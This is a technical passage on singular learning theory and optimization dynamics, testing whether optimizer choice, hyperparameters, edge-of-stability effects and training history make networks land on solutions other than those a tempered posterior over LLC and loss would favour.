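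An optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole can also produce a lower rank. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, which, like Muon, accounts for how the weights in a matrix interact. From the same starting weights, the network trained with Shampoo ended with a lower effective rank and forgot less of the earlier versions. They attribute the higher rank under SGD to its adjusting each weight as if the others were fixed, which makes it overshoot and spread what it learns over more directions than it needs.

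Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training based on test error, so neither the training loss nor the LLC matched across optimizers. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, and use them to argue that the optimizer, like the architecture, affects which functions a network can learn in practice.

### A test that needs no matching

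For Adam there is a way around the matching problem, which uses a symmetry of the loss. The layers of a transformer communicate through a vector called the residual stream: each layer reads from it through one set of matrices and adds to it through another. Rotate everything that writes to the stream by some rotation Q, and undo the rotation in everything that reads from it, and the network gives exactly the same outputs. The loss stays the same, and so does a Gaussian prior with equal variance for every weight, because rotations preserve length. Writing Qw for the rotated weights, it follows that

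p_β(Qw) = p_β(w)

for every rotation, every sample size and every temperature.

A network drawn from this posterior could have unusually large values along some direction in the residual stream, but that direction would be random. In a stream with 768 coordinates, the largest component of a random unit vector is typically about 0.12, so the direction would almost never line up with a coordinate axis. If trained networks regularly have exceptionally large values in a few coordinates, they did not come from a tempered posterior of this kind. This argument requires no measurement of loss or the LLC and applies to models of any size.

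SGD preserves the rotational symmetry. Rotating the starting weights rotates every gradient with them, so training ends at the rotated version of the same network. Muon's step U Vᵀ rotates in the same way. Adam's step does not, because Adam rescales each coordinate using that coordinate's past gradients. For example, suppose the gradient is (0.96, 0.28) and Adam uses only the latest gradient, so that it moves equally far in both coordinates. It then steps along (1, 1), which is 29 degrees away from the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (1, 0), Adam steps along the gradient itself, even though the loss is the same.

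In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues (2023) investigated why real transformers have special coordinates. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian values and much higher when a few coordinates dominate. They ruled out layer normalization and the rounding errors of finite-precision arithmetic as causes, and provisionally concluded that Adam's rescaling of each coordinate is responsible. Layer normalization was a serious candidate because it usually gives each coordinate its own adjustable gain, which breaks the symmetry in the loss itself, so a clean test has to leave those gains out.

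One control is to run Adam in randomly rotated coordinates by rotating the gradient, taking Adam's step, and rotating back. If Adam is the cause, the large values should follow the rotated axes. Another control is to train with an optimizer that respects the symmetry. Muon is a more practical choice than SGD, which trains language models of this type poorly. But practitioners usually still train some of the weights with Adam, as Cortesi and colleagues did, and using Adam on them could bring the special coordinates back.

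If the explanation is right, the exact and tempered posterior claims are false for Adam. It also counts against the reachable-regions claim. One can rotate a network gradually without changing its loss, so any natural region contains all the rotated copies, and a tempered posterior inside the region would have no special axes either. Replacing the Gaussian prior with one that favours the coordinate axes could explain Adam's special axes, but it would also predict them for SGD. The effective-landscape claim is still possible, because the term it adds for Adam may depend on the coordinates.

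The symmetry that makes the test clean also limits what it can show about which functions a network learns, because rotated copies of a network compute the same function. Special axes are therefore purely an internal difference, and Adam could favour certain axes while still learning each function with the probability the posterior assigns to it.

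## Hyperparameters that reverse the free-energy ordering

To test whether an optimizer's settings change which function a network learns, researchers can start with two solutions that compute different functions and have known free energies. They then train many networks with different learning rates, batch sizes or learning-rate schedules (rules for changing the learning rate during training) and count how often each solution appears. If some settings lead mostly to the solution with the higher free energy, those settings have reversed the free-energy ordering.

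The difficulty is that the ordering itself depends on β, and the learning rate and batch size may change β.

### Reversals that temperature can explain

Suppose that solution A has a loss lower than B's by 0.002 and an LLC higher by 10. If their constant terms are equal, their free energies under the tempered posterior differ by

F_B − F_A = 0.002 nβ − 10 log(nβ)

The posterior puts more mass on A when the first term is larger than the second, and the two are equal near nβ = 54,500. With n = 100,000 and β = 1, the terms are 200 and 115, so A has the lower free energy by 85 nats. With the same n and β = 0.4, they are 80 and 106, so B has the lower free energy by 26 nats.

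Suppose that SGD mostly finds A at a small learning rate and B at a large one. If the larger learning rate has the same effect as lowering β to 0.4, training follows the free-energy ordering in both cases, though the result would look like a reversal to someone who calculated the free energies at β = 1.

Measuring β separately could settle the matter. Within a region, the average loss under the tempered posterior exceeds the minimum by about λ/(nβ), the relation behind the LLC estimator. For λ = 100 and n = 100,000, the excess is 0.001 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 0.4. If the excess loss in both regions implies β = 0.4, the tempered posterior predicts B's success, but if it implies β = 1, B's success contradicts the prediction. However, SGD's noise is not equally strong in all directions, so the two regions might give different values of β. That would be evidence against a tempered posterior,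 but it would leave the experimenter without a single β at which to calculate the ordering.

### Dominated solutions

It is simpler to choose a pair whose free-energy ordering doesn't depend on β. If B has both a higher loss and a higher LLC than A, then A has the lower free energy whenever nβ is above 1. If training tends to produce B instead, no change of temperature within that range explains it. The same holds if B is worse in one of the two quantities and equal in the other. With equal losses, for example, B's free energy exceeds A's by (λ_B − λ_A) log(nβ), which is positive whenever nβ is above 1.

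The constant terms can still favour B. If they do so by c nats, A wins only where

nβ (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log(nβ) > c

so an experimenter has to calculate c or choose a pair so far apart that c could not plausibly make up the gap. The starting weights matter as well. If every run starts next to B, finding B at the end shows only that the runs did not travel far.

A dominated winner would refute the exact and tempered posterior claims for that optimizer, but not the reachable-regions claim if A and B lie in different regions, because the settings may have kept training from reaching A.

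### A learning rate limits the sharpness

To see how the settings could do that, consider full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so has no random noise. Near a minimum in one dimension, let the loss be ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, and a step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηS) x

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η. At S = 2/η, the weight jumps back and forth between two points. Above that value, each jump overshoots by more than the last. In several dimensions, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent can converge.

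This is enough to build a dominated winner by hand. Suppose that a landscape with two weights has two separate minima, and that near them, each in its own coordinates, the loss is

A: 25w₁²  B: 0.01 + 5w₁² + 5w₂²

A is a valley, flat along w₂, and B is a bowl. The last two columns of the table give the factor by which each gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum.

| Solution | Lowest loss | λ | Sharpness | Factor at η = 0.1 | Factor at η = 0.01 |
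|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 50 | −4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

A dominates B. With a uniform prior and a flat stretch of length 1 along A's valley, the posterior odds of A over B, including constants, are √(nβ/π) · exp(0.01nβ). The odds favor A whenever nβ is above about 3, and they reach about 390,000 to 1 at nβ = 1,000.

Gradient descent can settle at either minimum when η = 0.01, but only at B when η = 0.1. At the larger rate, a network that starts 0.001 units from the floor of A's valley is one unit away after five steps, while a network near B reaches the bottom in one step. A network exactly on the floor of A's valley would stay there, but random starting weights have no chance of landing on it exactly. Where the weights go after leaving A depends on the rest of the landscape, but if they come to rest at either minimum, it must be B. The larger learning rate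 therefore rules out the better solution, A, and a change in temperature can't be the reason, because there is no noise.

### Why sharpness and the LLC can disagree

The example works because sharpness is the curvature in the steepest direction, while the LLC depends on how many directions raise the loss and what power of the distance the loss grows with, not on how steep those directions are. In a network with 1,000 weights, a solution that has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and is exactly flat in the others has a sharpness of 1,000 and an LLC of 1/2. A solution with a curvature of 1 in every direction has a sharpness of 1 and an LLC of 500.

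Curvature in a single direction also has little effect on the posterior. Raising it from 10 to 50 adds ½ log 5, or 0.8 nats, to the free energy. But for gradient descent at η = 0.1, the same change makes a stable minimum unstable.

So a finding that large learning rates lead to less sharp solutions is, by itself, weak evidence about the free-energy ordering. Sharpness and the LLC may also fall together. In the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues, higher learning rates went with lower estimated LLCs, whereas in the example above the higher learning rate forces training into the solution with the higher LLC. The example shows that training can end in a dominated solution, but the measured trend is no reason to think that this happens often.

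### What real networks do at the limit

Neural network losses are not quadratic, and gradient descent can pass the sharpness limit of 2/η without diverging, which the quadratic calculation does not predict. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. The sharpness rose during training and reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate more and more widely along the steepest direction, and the loss went up. But the sharpness then dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle began again. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed near 200 while the loss fell over the long run. Cohen and other co-workers had named this regime the edge of stability in 2021.

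Cohen and colleagues take their explanation of the drop in sharpness from earlier work by Damian and others. Let the weights oscillate around a point w̄, with current displacement x along the steepest direction u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second drives the oscillation and averages to zero, because x is positive about as much as it is negative. The third is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness, and it does not average to zero because x² is never negative. Each step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, more strongly when the oscillations are larger, which is called self-stabilization.

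A dominated winner is harder to obtain than the example suggests, because gradient descent can move along a valley to a flatter part. In the example, A's valley had a sharpness of 50 all along its floor, so gradient descent could not settle anywhere in it. If the sharpness varies and falls below 20 somewhere, oscillations can push the weights along the floor to that part, and training may end at A. A solution with a low LLC tends to have many flat directions like the valley floor. To exclude such a solution, the learning rate has to be too large for every part of the valley that training could reach.

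Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. When one direction is at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S], with σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

where σ² is the variance of the oscillations. They did not fit σ² to the data. They observed that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, and this is the only value that cancels its tendency to rise. The flow amounts to gradient flow confined to the part of weight space where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When the gradient points out of that part, the weights slide along its boundary.

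The learning rate therefore sets both how fast the weights move, which alone would not change their path, and where the boundary lies, which does. In several architectures, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training and predicted the size of the oscillations, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away from the weights. The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and it tends to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, partly because of large spikes in training. Cohen and colleagues derived it by informal reasoning and tested it only on full-batch training.

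For full-batch gradient descent, this is good evidence that the learning rate affects the path by some means other than random noise. It also partly supports the effective-landscape claim, since one can describe the flow as following the original loss without letting sharpness exceed 2/η, and Cohen and colleagues checked this description on many runs. But the central flow predicts the path from a given start, not how often training would reach A or B from random starts, and the experiments did not compare the LLCs of competing solutions.

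### The edge for small batches

With small batches, each step follows the gradient of a different loss, and the average curvature no longer sets the limit on the learning rate. For example, a model with one weight x might have two training examples, with losses 0 and 10x². The average loss is 5x², with curvature 10, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.2. If SGD instead uses one example at a time with η = 0.15, the first example leaves x unchanged and the second multiplies it by 1 − 0.15 · 20 = −2. The distance from the minimum therefore doubles about every other step and never shrinks.

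Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that takes account of this, which they call Batch Sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B. The ratio is the curvature along SGD's steps. In the example, only the second batch has a nonzero gradient, so the Batch Sharpness is 20 and the limit on η is 0.1, half the full-batch limit.

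Andreyev and Beneventano trained image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there for every batch size they tried. The ordinary sharpness settled below 2/η, and smaller batches made it settle lower still. This gives a reason for the old observation that small batches lead to flatter solutions. They prove that SGD is unstable on a quadratic approximation when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, but they do not have a full theory of why training stays at the limit. They tested only image classification, mostly at fixed learning rates, and did not study momentum or Adam.

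In an experiment directly relevant to temperature, they compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with three kinds of noisy full-batch gradient descent. The first added Gaussian noise to the gradient equally in all directions. The second added it with a different strength for each parameter, as in SGD's noise. The third gave the training examples random Gaussian weights at each step, which makes the curvature fluctuate as well as the gradient. Only SGD and the third method kept the sharpness well below 2/η.

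Adding noise of equal strength in all directions, as a Langevin sampler does, did not reproduce the effect of a smaller batch on sharpness. It should have if a smaller batch affected training only by lowering β, so this result is evidence against the tempered-posterior claim at practical step sizes. The experiment compared sharpness during training, so it does not show that SGD and the noisy methods would end at different solutions.

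Andreyev and Beneventano also changed the settings during training. When they reduced the learning rate, the sharpness rose again, but it levelled off below the value it reaches when the smaller learning rate is used from the start. Two networks with the same data and the same final settings had different sharpness because of their earlier settings. If the difference is permanent, the training path determines sharpness. But the difference could be temporary, because a network at the edge of stability is usually still reducing its loss and has not settled into a long-run distribution.

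SGD's loss fluctuates even far from any instability, so fluctuations alone don't show that the limit is keeping training away from a solution. Beneventano (2026) suggests a restart test in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*. The experimenter saves the network partway through training, then continues one copy with the same settings and another with a slightly higher learning rate or smaller batch. The network was near the limit if the loss suddenly jumps only in the second copy, but not if that copy's fluctuations just grow a little.

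A similar test for a pair of known solutions would be to train a network to solution A at a small learning rate, then switch to the large one. If the weights leave A, the large learning rate makes A unstable. If they stay, A is stable at both rates, and training from scratch at the large rate must fail to reach it for some other reason, such as taking a different path early on.

### Muon and the learning-rate schedule

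As a schedule lowers the learning rate η, the stability limit 2/η rises, so solutions that were unstable early in training become stable later. Whether training then reaches them depends on where the weights ended up under the earlier learning rate.

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Muon's solutions had lower adaptive sharpness than those of SGD and Adam at a fixed learning rate, but higher when the rate decayed linearly. The decay reduced adaptive sharpness by a factor of about 6 for SGD and 3 for Adam, but by only 13% for Muon.

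This reversal is in an ordering by sharpness, and it provides little evidence about free energy. The networks also fitted their training data to different degrees. At a fixed learning rate, the average training accuracy was 97% for Muon, 91% for Adam and 87% for SGD, and with the schedule all three reached 98% or more. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss usually falls as a network becomes more confident of the right answers, so better fit alone could account for much of the drop in sharpness. The study also tuned each optimizer's settings, apparently separately for each schedule, so the schedule was probably not the only thing that changed. The reversal also depends on how sharpness is measured. Without the correction for the scale of the weights, Adam's solutions were sharper than Muon's under both schedules.

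For optimizers with a preconditioner P, the relevant sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of PH, where H is the Hessian. With momentum of 0.9, the expected limit on this sharpness is 3.8/η. In the study's small network, trained on the full batch, sharpness stayed near the limit with Adam but went well above it with Muon, and training did not diverge. The study suggests that Muon's steps do not line up with the steepest directions of PH, but leaves Muon's true limit an open question.

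A weight matrix with only one entry shows how this can happen. Muon without momentum moves that weight by exactly η at every step, whatever the curvature, so near a minimum the weight hops from one side to the other and stays within η of it. In the earlier example, if w₁ were such a weight and η = 0.1, Muon could stay in A's valley, but gradient descent could not. While w₁ hopped between −0.05 and 0.05, the loss would be 0.0625, which is above B's lowest loss, but it would fall to A's minimum as the learning rate decayed. So a learning rate that rules out a solution for gradient descent need not rule it out for Muon, and researchers can't yet use a sharpness limit to predict which solutions Muon will miss.

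None of these experiments shows that training favors a dominated solution in a real network. They show that the optimizer's settings affect sharpness, but they don't identify two solutions, report the loss and LLC of each, and count how often training reaches each one. The closest example is perhaps the memorizing solution that Spectral GD found in the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, which fits the data as well as SGD's solution and probably has a higher LLC. But that network was small and linear, and the LLCs have not been estimated. Systems whose competing solutions are already known are better places to look for an example.

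### The polygon network

The clearest of these is the polygon network of Chen and colleagues, the toy model of superposition. It has 18 weights, and they calculated the exact losses of its main solutions and the LLCs of several. Besides the pentagon and the hexagon, they analyse a variant of the pentagon called 5⁺. Both pentagons represent five of the six inputs and ignore the sixth. In the sixth place, the ordinary pentagon outputs zero, while 5⁺ always outputs the input's average value, 1/12.

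| Solution | Loss | λ | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺ | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

The last column is the part of the constant term that comes from the prior, which favours small weights. The hexagon has the same LLC as 5⁺ and a lower loss, so its free energy is lower before the prior is counted. The prior favours 5⁺ by 2.75 nats, which is enough to put 5⁺ ahead of the hexagon when nβ is below about 200, but in most of that range the ordinary pentagon is well ahead of both. At every nβ above 50, at least one of the hexagon and the ordinary pentagon beats 5⁺ by more than 5 nats. According to the formula, 5⁺ holds no more than about half a percent of the tempered posterior at any temperature.

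With 1,000 training examples, some SGD runs moved from the pentagon to 5⁺, even though the free-energy formula ranks the hexagon above 5⁺. At that sample size and β = 1, the hexagon's advantage is 10.9 nats, or odds of about 50,000 to 1.

The experiment did not test the landscape account, although its result looks like one that a critic of that account would want. Chen and colleagues started one set of runs close to a four-sided solution, which made transitions easier to observe, and another at samples from the posterior for 100 training examples. The only learning rate they give is 0.005, with batches of 20. The runs therefore don't show how often SGD would reach 5⁺ from ordinary starting weights, or whether other settings would change that. Chen and colleagues also prove only that 5⁺ is a critical point, where the gradient is zero. If it is a saddle and not a minimum, SGD would eventually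 leave it. The constants in the table come from the prior alone and omit the volume prefactor, which could shift the half a percent considerably.

A proper version of this experiment would take little compute. Researchers could draw starting weights from the prior, train thousands of copies at each of several learning rates and batch sizes, and count the final polygons. They could predict which learning rates should exclude the hexagon by calculating each polygon's sharpness beforehand. If 5⁺ made up 10% of the settled networks at some setting, a tempered posterior could explain it only if the missing constants contributed at least 3 nats. Researchers could check whether the constants are that large by sampling the posterior directly, as Chen and colleagues did for the switch from pentagon to hexagon.

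### Two algorithms for checking brackets

*Patterning* studies a transformer trained to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. A network can solve this task by checking that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, a rule called Nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of both brackets but in the wrong order, so a network can also get every training example right by checking only that the numbers are equal, a rule called Equal-Count. Researchers can tell which rule a network has learned by testing it on the missing strings, which Nested rejects and Equal-Count accepts.

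Since the two rules have equal loss, the researchers tried to control which one training finds by changing the data so as to change the gap between their LLCs. They used susceptibilities, which measure how giving more weight to one training example would change the LLC at each solution. They then generated more examples of two kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. These should raise the LLC of Nested.
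- "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of either bracket and spend most of their length with more closing than opening brackets. These should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

The researchers added each kind to its own modified training set. In both sets, the two rules still gave the same answer on every example. The researchers trained 100 networks on each modified set and 100 on the original, and measured the networks' average accuracy on the missing strings. An average near 1 means that nearly all the networks learned Nested.

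| Training set | Effect on the estimated LLCs | Average accuracy on missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

Both changes shifted the outcome in the direction the posterior predicts. The second was meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count but instead lowered that of Nested. The gap between the LLCs still moved in favour of Nested, and training outcomes shifted the same way. This makes the result somewhat more convincing, because the outcome followed the measured LLCs rather than the researchers' original plan.

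*Patterning* counts these results as further evidence that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because new data change the path of training as well as the posterior. For example, a network can easily reject a string by counting if the string is correct except for two surplus brackets at the end. Adding more such strings could push the network towards counting early in training, whatever the LLCs of the final solutions. The direction of the shift therefore doesn't show whether the posterior or the training path caused it.

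The size of the change might show whether training reproduces the posterior odds. If the average accuracy is roughly the share of networks that learned Nested, the "almost equal" strings raised the odds of Nested from 0.45 to 0.99, a change of 0.8 nats. With nβ around 22,000, log(nβ) is 10, so a change of 0.08 in the LLC gap would produce that shift in the posterior. If the real change in the gap was several units, the posterior odds should have moved by a factor of many billions. The same problem arises with the original training set, where both rules turned up often. Under the exact posterior, that would happen only if the two LLCs were almost equal or the constant terms canceled the difference. Errors in the estimated LLCs make the comparison difficult, but a large mismatch would suggest that training follows the direction of the free-energy gap without reproducing the odds.

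The bracket task also suits a search for a dominated winner. Both rules can fit the training data perfectly, and when their losses are closely matched, changing β cannot reverse their order if their LLCs clearly differ. Researchers could keep the original data, establish which rule has the lower LLC, and retrain at a range of learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, which *Patterning* held fixed while it changed the data. If one setting led mostly to Nested and another mostly to Equal-Count, one of them would be producing the dominated rule, the one with the higher LLC, unless the constant terms outweighed the LLC gap. Researchers could then take a network that had learned the lower-LLC rule and continue training it at that setting, to find out whether the setting makes that rule unstable or only hard to reach.

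## Different training histories followed by the same final data

The posterior depends on the network's current training data, not on data it saw earlier. If the landscape determines the outcome, networks with different histories should end up with the same distribution of outcomes after enough training on the same final data. This test doesn't require matching loss or LLC, because both groups use the same optimizer and settings and should have the same β. If one history regularly leads to a lower loss, that is evidence that the outcome depends on the path. Nobody knows in advance how much training on the final data is enough.

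### The common-relaxation design

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, calls one version of this test common relaxation. It works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the same random starting weights.
2. Train one copy on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A.
3. Train both on a final dataset C, with the same batches in the same order.
4. Compare the two networks during and after C.

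Without the shared final data, C, each copy would be better at whatever it was trained on last, because networks lose much of what they learned when they are then trained on other data. Both copies also need the same number of steps in each phase, because a network can keep changing long after it fits its data.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, list what training carries from one phase to the next besides the weights: the running averages of momentum and Adam, the running statistics of batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations using averages over batches), and the position in the data order. A running average with decay rate r has a half-life of log 0.5 / log r steps, which is 6.6 steps at a typical momentum setting of 0.9 and 693 steps at 0.999, Adam's usual setting for squared gradients. The averages from the earlier phase fade well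 before a 10,000-step phase ends, but at the start of C they can push the two copies in different directions. An experimenter has to reset the averages to learn what the weights alone carry over.

The design also needs a twin pair, meaning two copies with the same training history. Suppose that training on C leads to one of two equally likely solutions, whatever came before. Two copies with opposite histories will then end in different solutions half the time, which looks like an effect of history. But twins will also do so if something small separated them early on. To measure how far runs drift apart without a difference in history, the experimenter changes the weights of one twin by, say, one part in a million, gives both the same phases in the same order, and measures the distance between them at the end of C, since training can magnify tiny differences.

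A change this small might not have time to grow to its full size. Opposite histories could then end further apart than the twins simply because they were further apart when C began. To control for this, a second pair of twins goes through the same phases but with differently shuffled batches within A and B. If opposite histories end no further apart than this second pair, reversing the phases may have had no more effect than choosing another random seed.

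### MNIST digits in two orders

Mutlu trained twenty pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, using the digits 0 to 4 as A, the digits 5 to 9 as B and 50,000 images of all ten digits as C. A and B each lasted ten passes through the data, and C lasted 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes. Mutlu used SGD with momentum and no weight decay, and reset the momentum before C began.

A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks had at least 97% test accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this criterion.

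To compare the networks internally, Mutlu recorded the activations of two layers on 2,000 test images and computed their centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per image, one column per unit and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each norm is the Frobenius norm. CKA is 1 for identical activations, and renumbering the units or rotating the activations does not change it. Mutlu's measure of representation difference is 1 minus the average CKA of the two layers. In the matched pairs it averaged 0.139, and the two networks gave different answers on about 3.1% of test images.

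That disagreement is close to the largest possible. After 10,000 steps on C, networks with the two histories had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%. Two networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so a pair could disagree on at most 2.91% of images on average. They disagreed on 2.74%. If all these figures come from the same test images, the two networks in a pair made almost entirely different mistakes.

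Mutlu then trained five pairs on C for 50,000 steps, or 128 passes through the data. The representation difference averaged 0.153 after 10,000 steps, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. With only five pairs, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.060), but the difference showed no sign of shrinking. The effect also occurred when A and B contained the same ten digits, upright in A and turned by 90 degrees in B. All five pairs matched in accuracy but still had a representation difference of 0.162.

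The two networks in a pair nevertheless contained much the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations of one layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the probes' average accuracy differed by 0.09 points between the two training histories, and an equivalence test put the difference within half a point.

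Mutlu does not report a twin control. Two independent samples from the same posterior would also differ in their representations and make some different mistakes, so the figures of 0.139 and 3.1% do not show that reversing the phases had any effect.

A smaller result in the same study is better evidence that history has an effect, because it has a consistent direction. With only 50 labelled images per digit, probes did better on networks that had seen the digits 0 to 4 first. The advantage averaged 0.5 points over five repetitions of the probe training and appeared in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.011). Twins have no reason to differ in the same direction from one seed to the next. The evidence is still modest, because the p-value is not corrected for the other amounts of probe data that Mutlu tried, and 10,000 steps may have been too few for the effect to disappear.

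Mutlu matched the pairs of networks on test accuracy, but not on training loss or local learning coefficient (LLC). The networks were also trained without weight decay, so they may never have reached a minimum. The result therefore does not show that training history determined which of several solutions with equal free energy the networks reached.

The representation difference may have persisted because some units had stopped responding. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every image in C outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it keeps outputting zero unless changes in earlier layers make its input positive. Mutlu repeated the long experiment with LeakyReLU units, which let 1% of a negative input through and so always receive some gradient. At the same learning rate, the representation difference after 50,000 steps was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. It was lower with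 LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the gap between the two kinds of unit was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

### A detour in fine-tuning a language model

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers so that it gives the preferred answer a higher probability relative to a fixed reference model, usually the model before fine-tuning. It has a setting that most papers call β, written b here because it is not an inverse temperature.

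In the objective from which DPO derives, b is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pollanen describes a larger b as stronger pressure to satisfy the preferences, which is nearly the opposite reading. Both have some basis in a short run, since a larger b multiplies the gradient at the start but also makes the loss level off sooner. The test of history does not depend on which reading is right, because both routes in Pollanen's experiment end at the same b:

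| Measure | Direct route: 200 steps at b = 0.01 | Detour: 200 steps at b = 0.02, then 200 at b = 0.01 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Each score is the average amount by which the correct answer's log probability exceeds a wrong answer's, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. The logic score comes from only three questions. Pollanen ran each route with five random seeds, and the detour scored lower on all three measures in every seed.

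The main weakness of the experiment is that the detour had twice as many training steps. Another 200 steps at b = 0.01 might have lowered the logic score just as much, which a control with 400 steps at b = 0.01 would test. The final stages must also use the same reference model, because it is part of the loss, and start with the same AdamW running averages. Pollanen does not say whether the detour's second stage began with fresh averages.

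Even with these controls, 200 steps of four preference pairs each is a very short final phase. An effect of b = 0.02 on the logic score that lasted through this phase would matter to anyone who fine-tunes models this way, but longer training at b = 0.01 might still remove it.

### The order of the examples

History can also differ within a single dataset. If a network takes one step on batch A and another on batch B, the first step moves the weights to a place where B's gradient is slightly different. Write g for a batch's gradient and H for its Hessian. To leading order, the weights after A then B differ from the weights after B then A by

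η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Swapping the order of A and B reverses the sign of the difference. When the examples are reshuffled before every pass, A comes before B about as often as after it, so these differences tend to cancel. With a fixed order, they keep the same sign and can accumulate.

In *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), this made the difference between learning a task and not learning it. LeDoux trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. All runs had the same training pairs, starting weights and AdamW settings, and differed only in the order of the pairs:

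| Order of the training pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, then by that number | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, repeated in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order in every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

The network trained with a new order in every pass had memorized its training pairs. A network that memorized these pairs and also learned that a + b equals b + a would score about 0.30% on the test, because about 0.30% of the remaining pairs are training pairs with the two numbers swapped.

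The loss and the posterior are the same in all four cases, but the result is not clear evidence that the training path decides what a network learns, because the fixed orders may only have led to the same final outcome sooner. LeDoux describes the reshuffled run as an ordinary case of grokking, in which generalization would come much later, and trained the reshuffled network with only one seed. In a preliminary experiment with numbers modulo 97 and 26.5% of the pairs, the reshuffled network also generalized, about 20% later than the networks with fixed orders.

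The networks' internal solutions are stronger evidence. A network can do modular addition by representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies. With the sorted order based on 99, the strongest frequency was 101 (9,973/99 rounded to the nearest whole number) in all six seeds, although each seed had its own random set of training pairs.

No posterior for this task could favor 101 in that way. Multiplying every number by a constant modulo 9,973 turns one correct addition into another and exchanges the frequencies. The network has a separate set of weights for each number, and a Gaussian prior is the same for every set, so over random choices of training pairs, each of the 4,986 frequencies is equally likely to be strongest. The chance that 101 would be strongest in all of six independent posterior samples is below one in 10²². The choice of frequency is therefore trajectory-determined, at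 least in runs of this length, which is evidence against the exact and tempered posterior claims. It isn't evidence against the reachable-regions claim if networks with different frequencies lie in different regions.

Two networks that have learned the task perfectly with different frequencies give the same answers, so the difference is internal. The experiment also has no shared final phase, since each network kept its own data order until the end. Researchers could test whether the frequency of 101 survives by continuing to train the networks that generalized, with a new random order in every pass.

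### Starting from a bad solution

In an older experiment, reported in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) gave image classifiers a deliberately harmful history. They first trained the networks on copies of the training images with random labels until the networks had memorized those labels, and then switched to the correct ones. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. In every case the network fitted all or very nearly all of the training images.

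| Training with the correct labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD left the network's weights close to where training on random labels had put them. During training on correct labels, the weights moved a distance of 0.21 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from a random initialization. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD repairing a bad solution just enough to fit the new labels.

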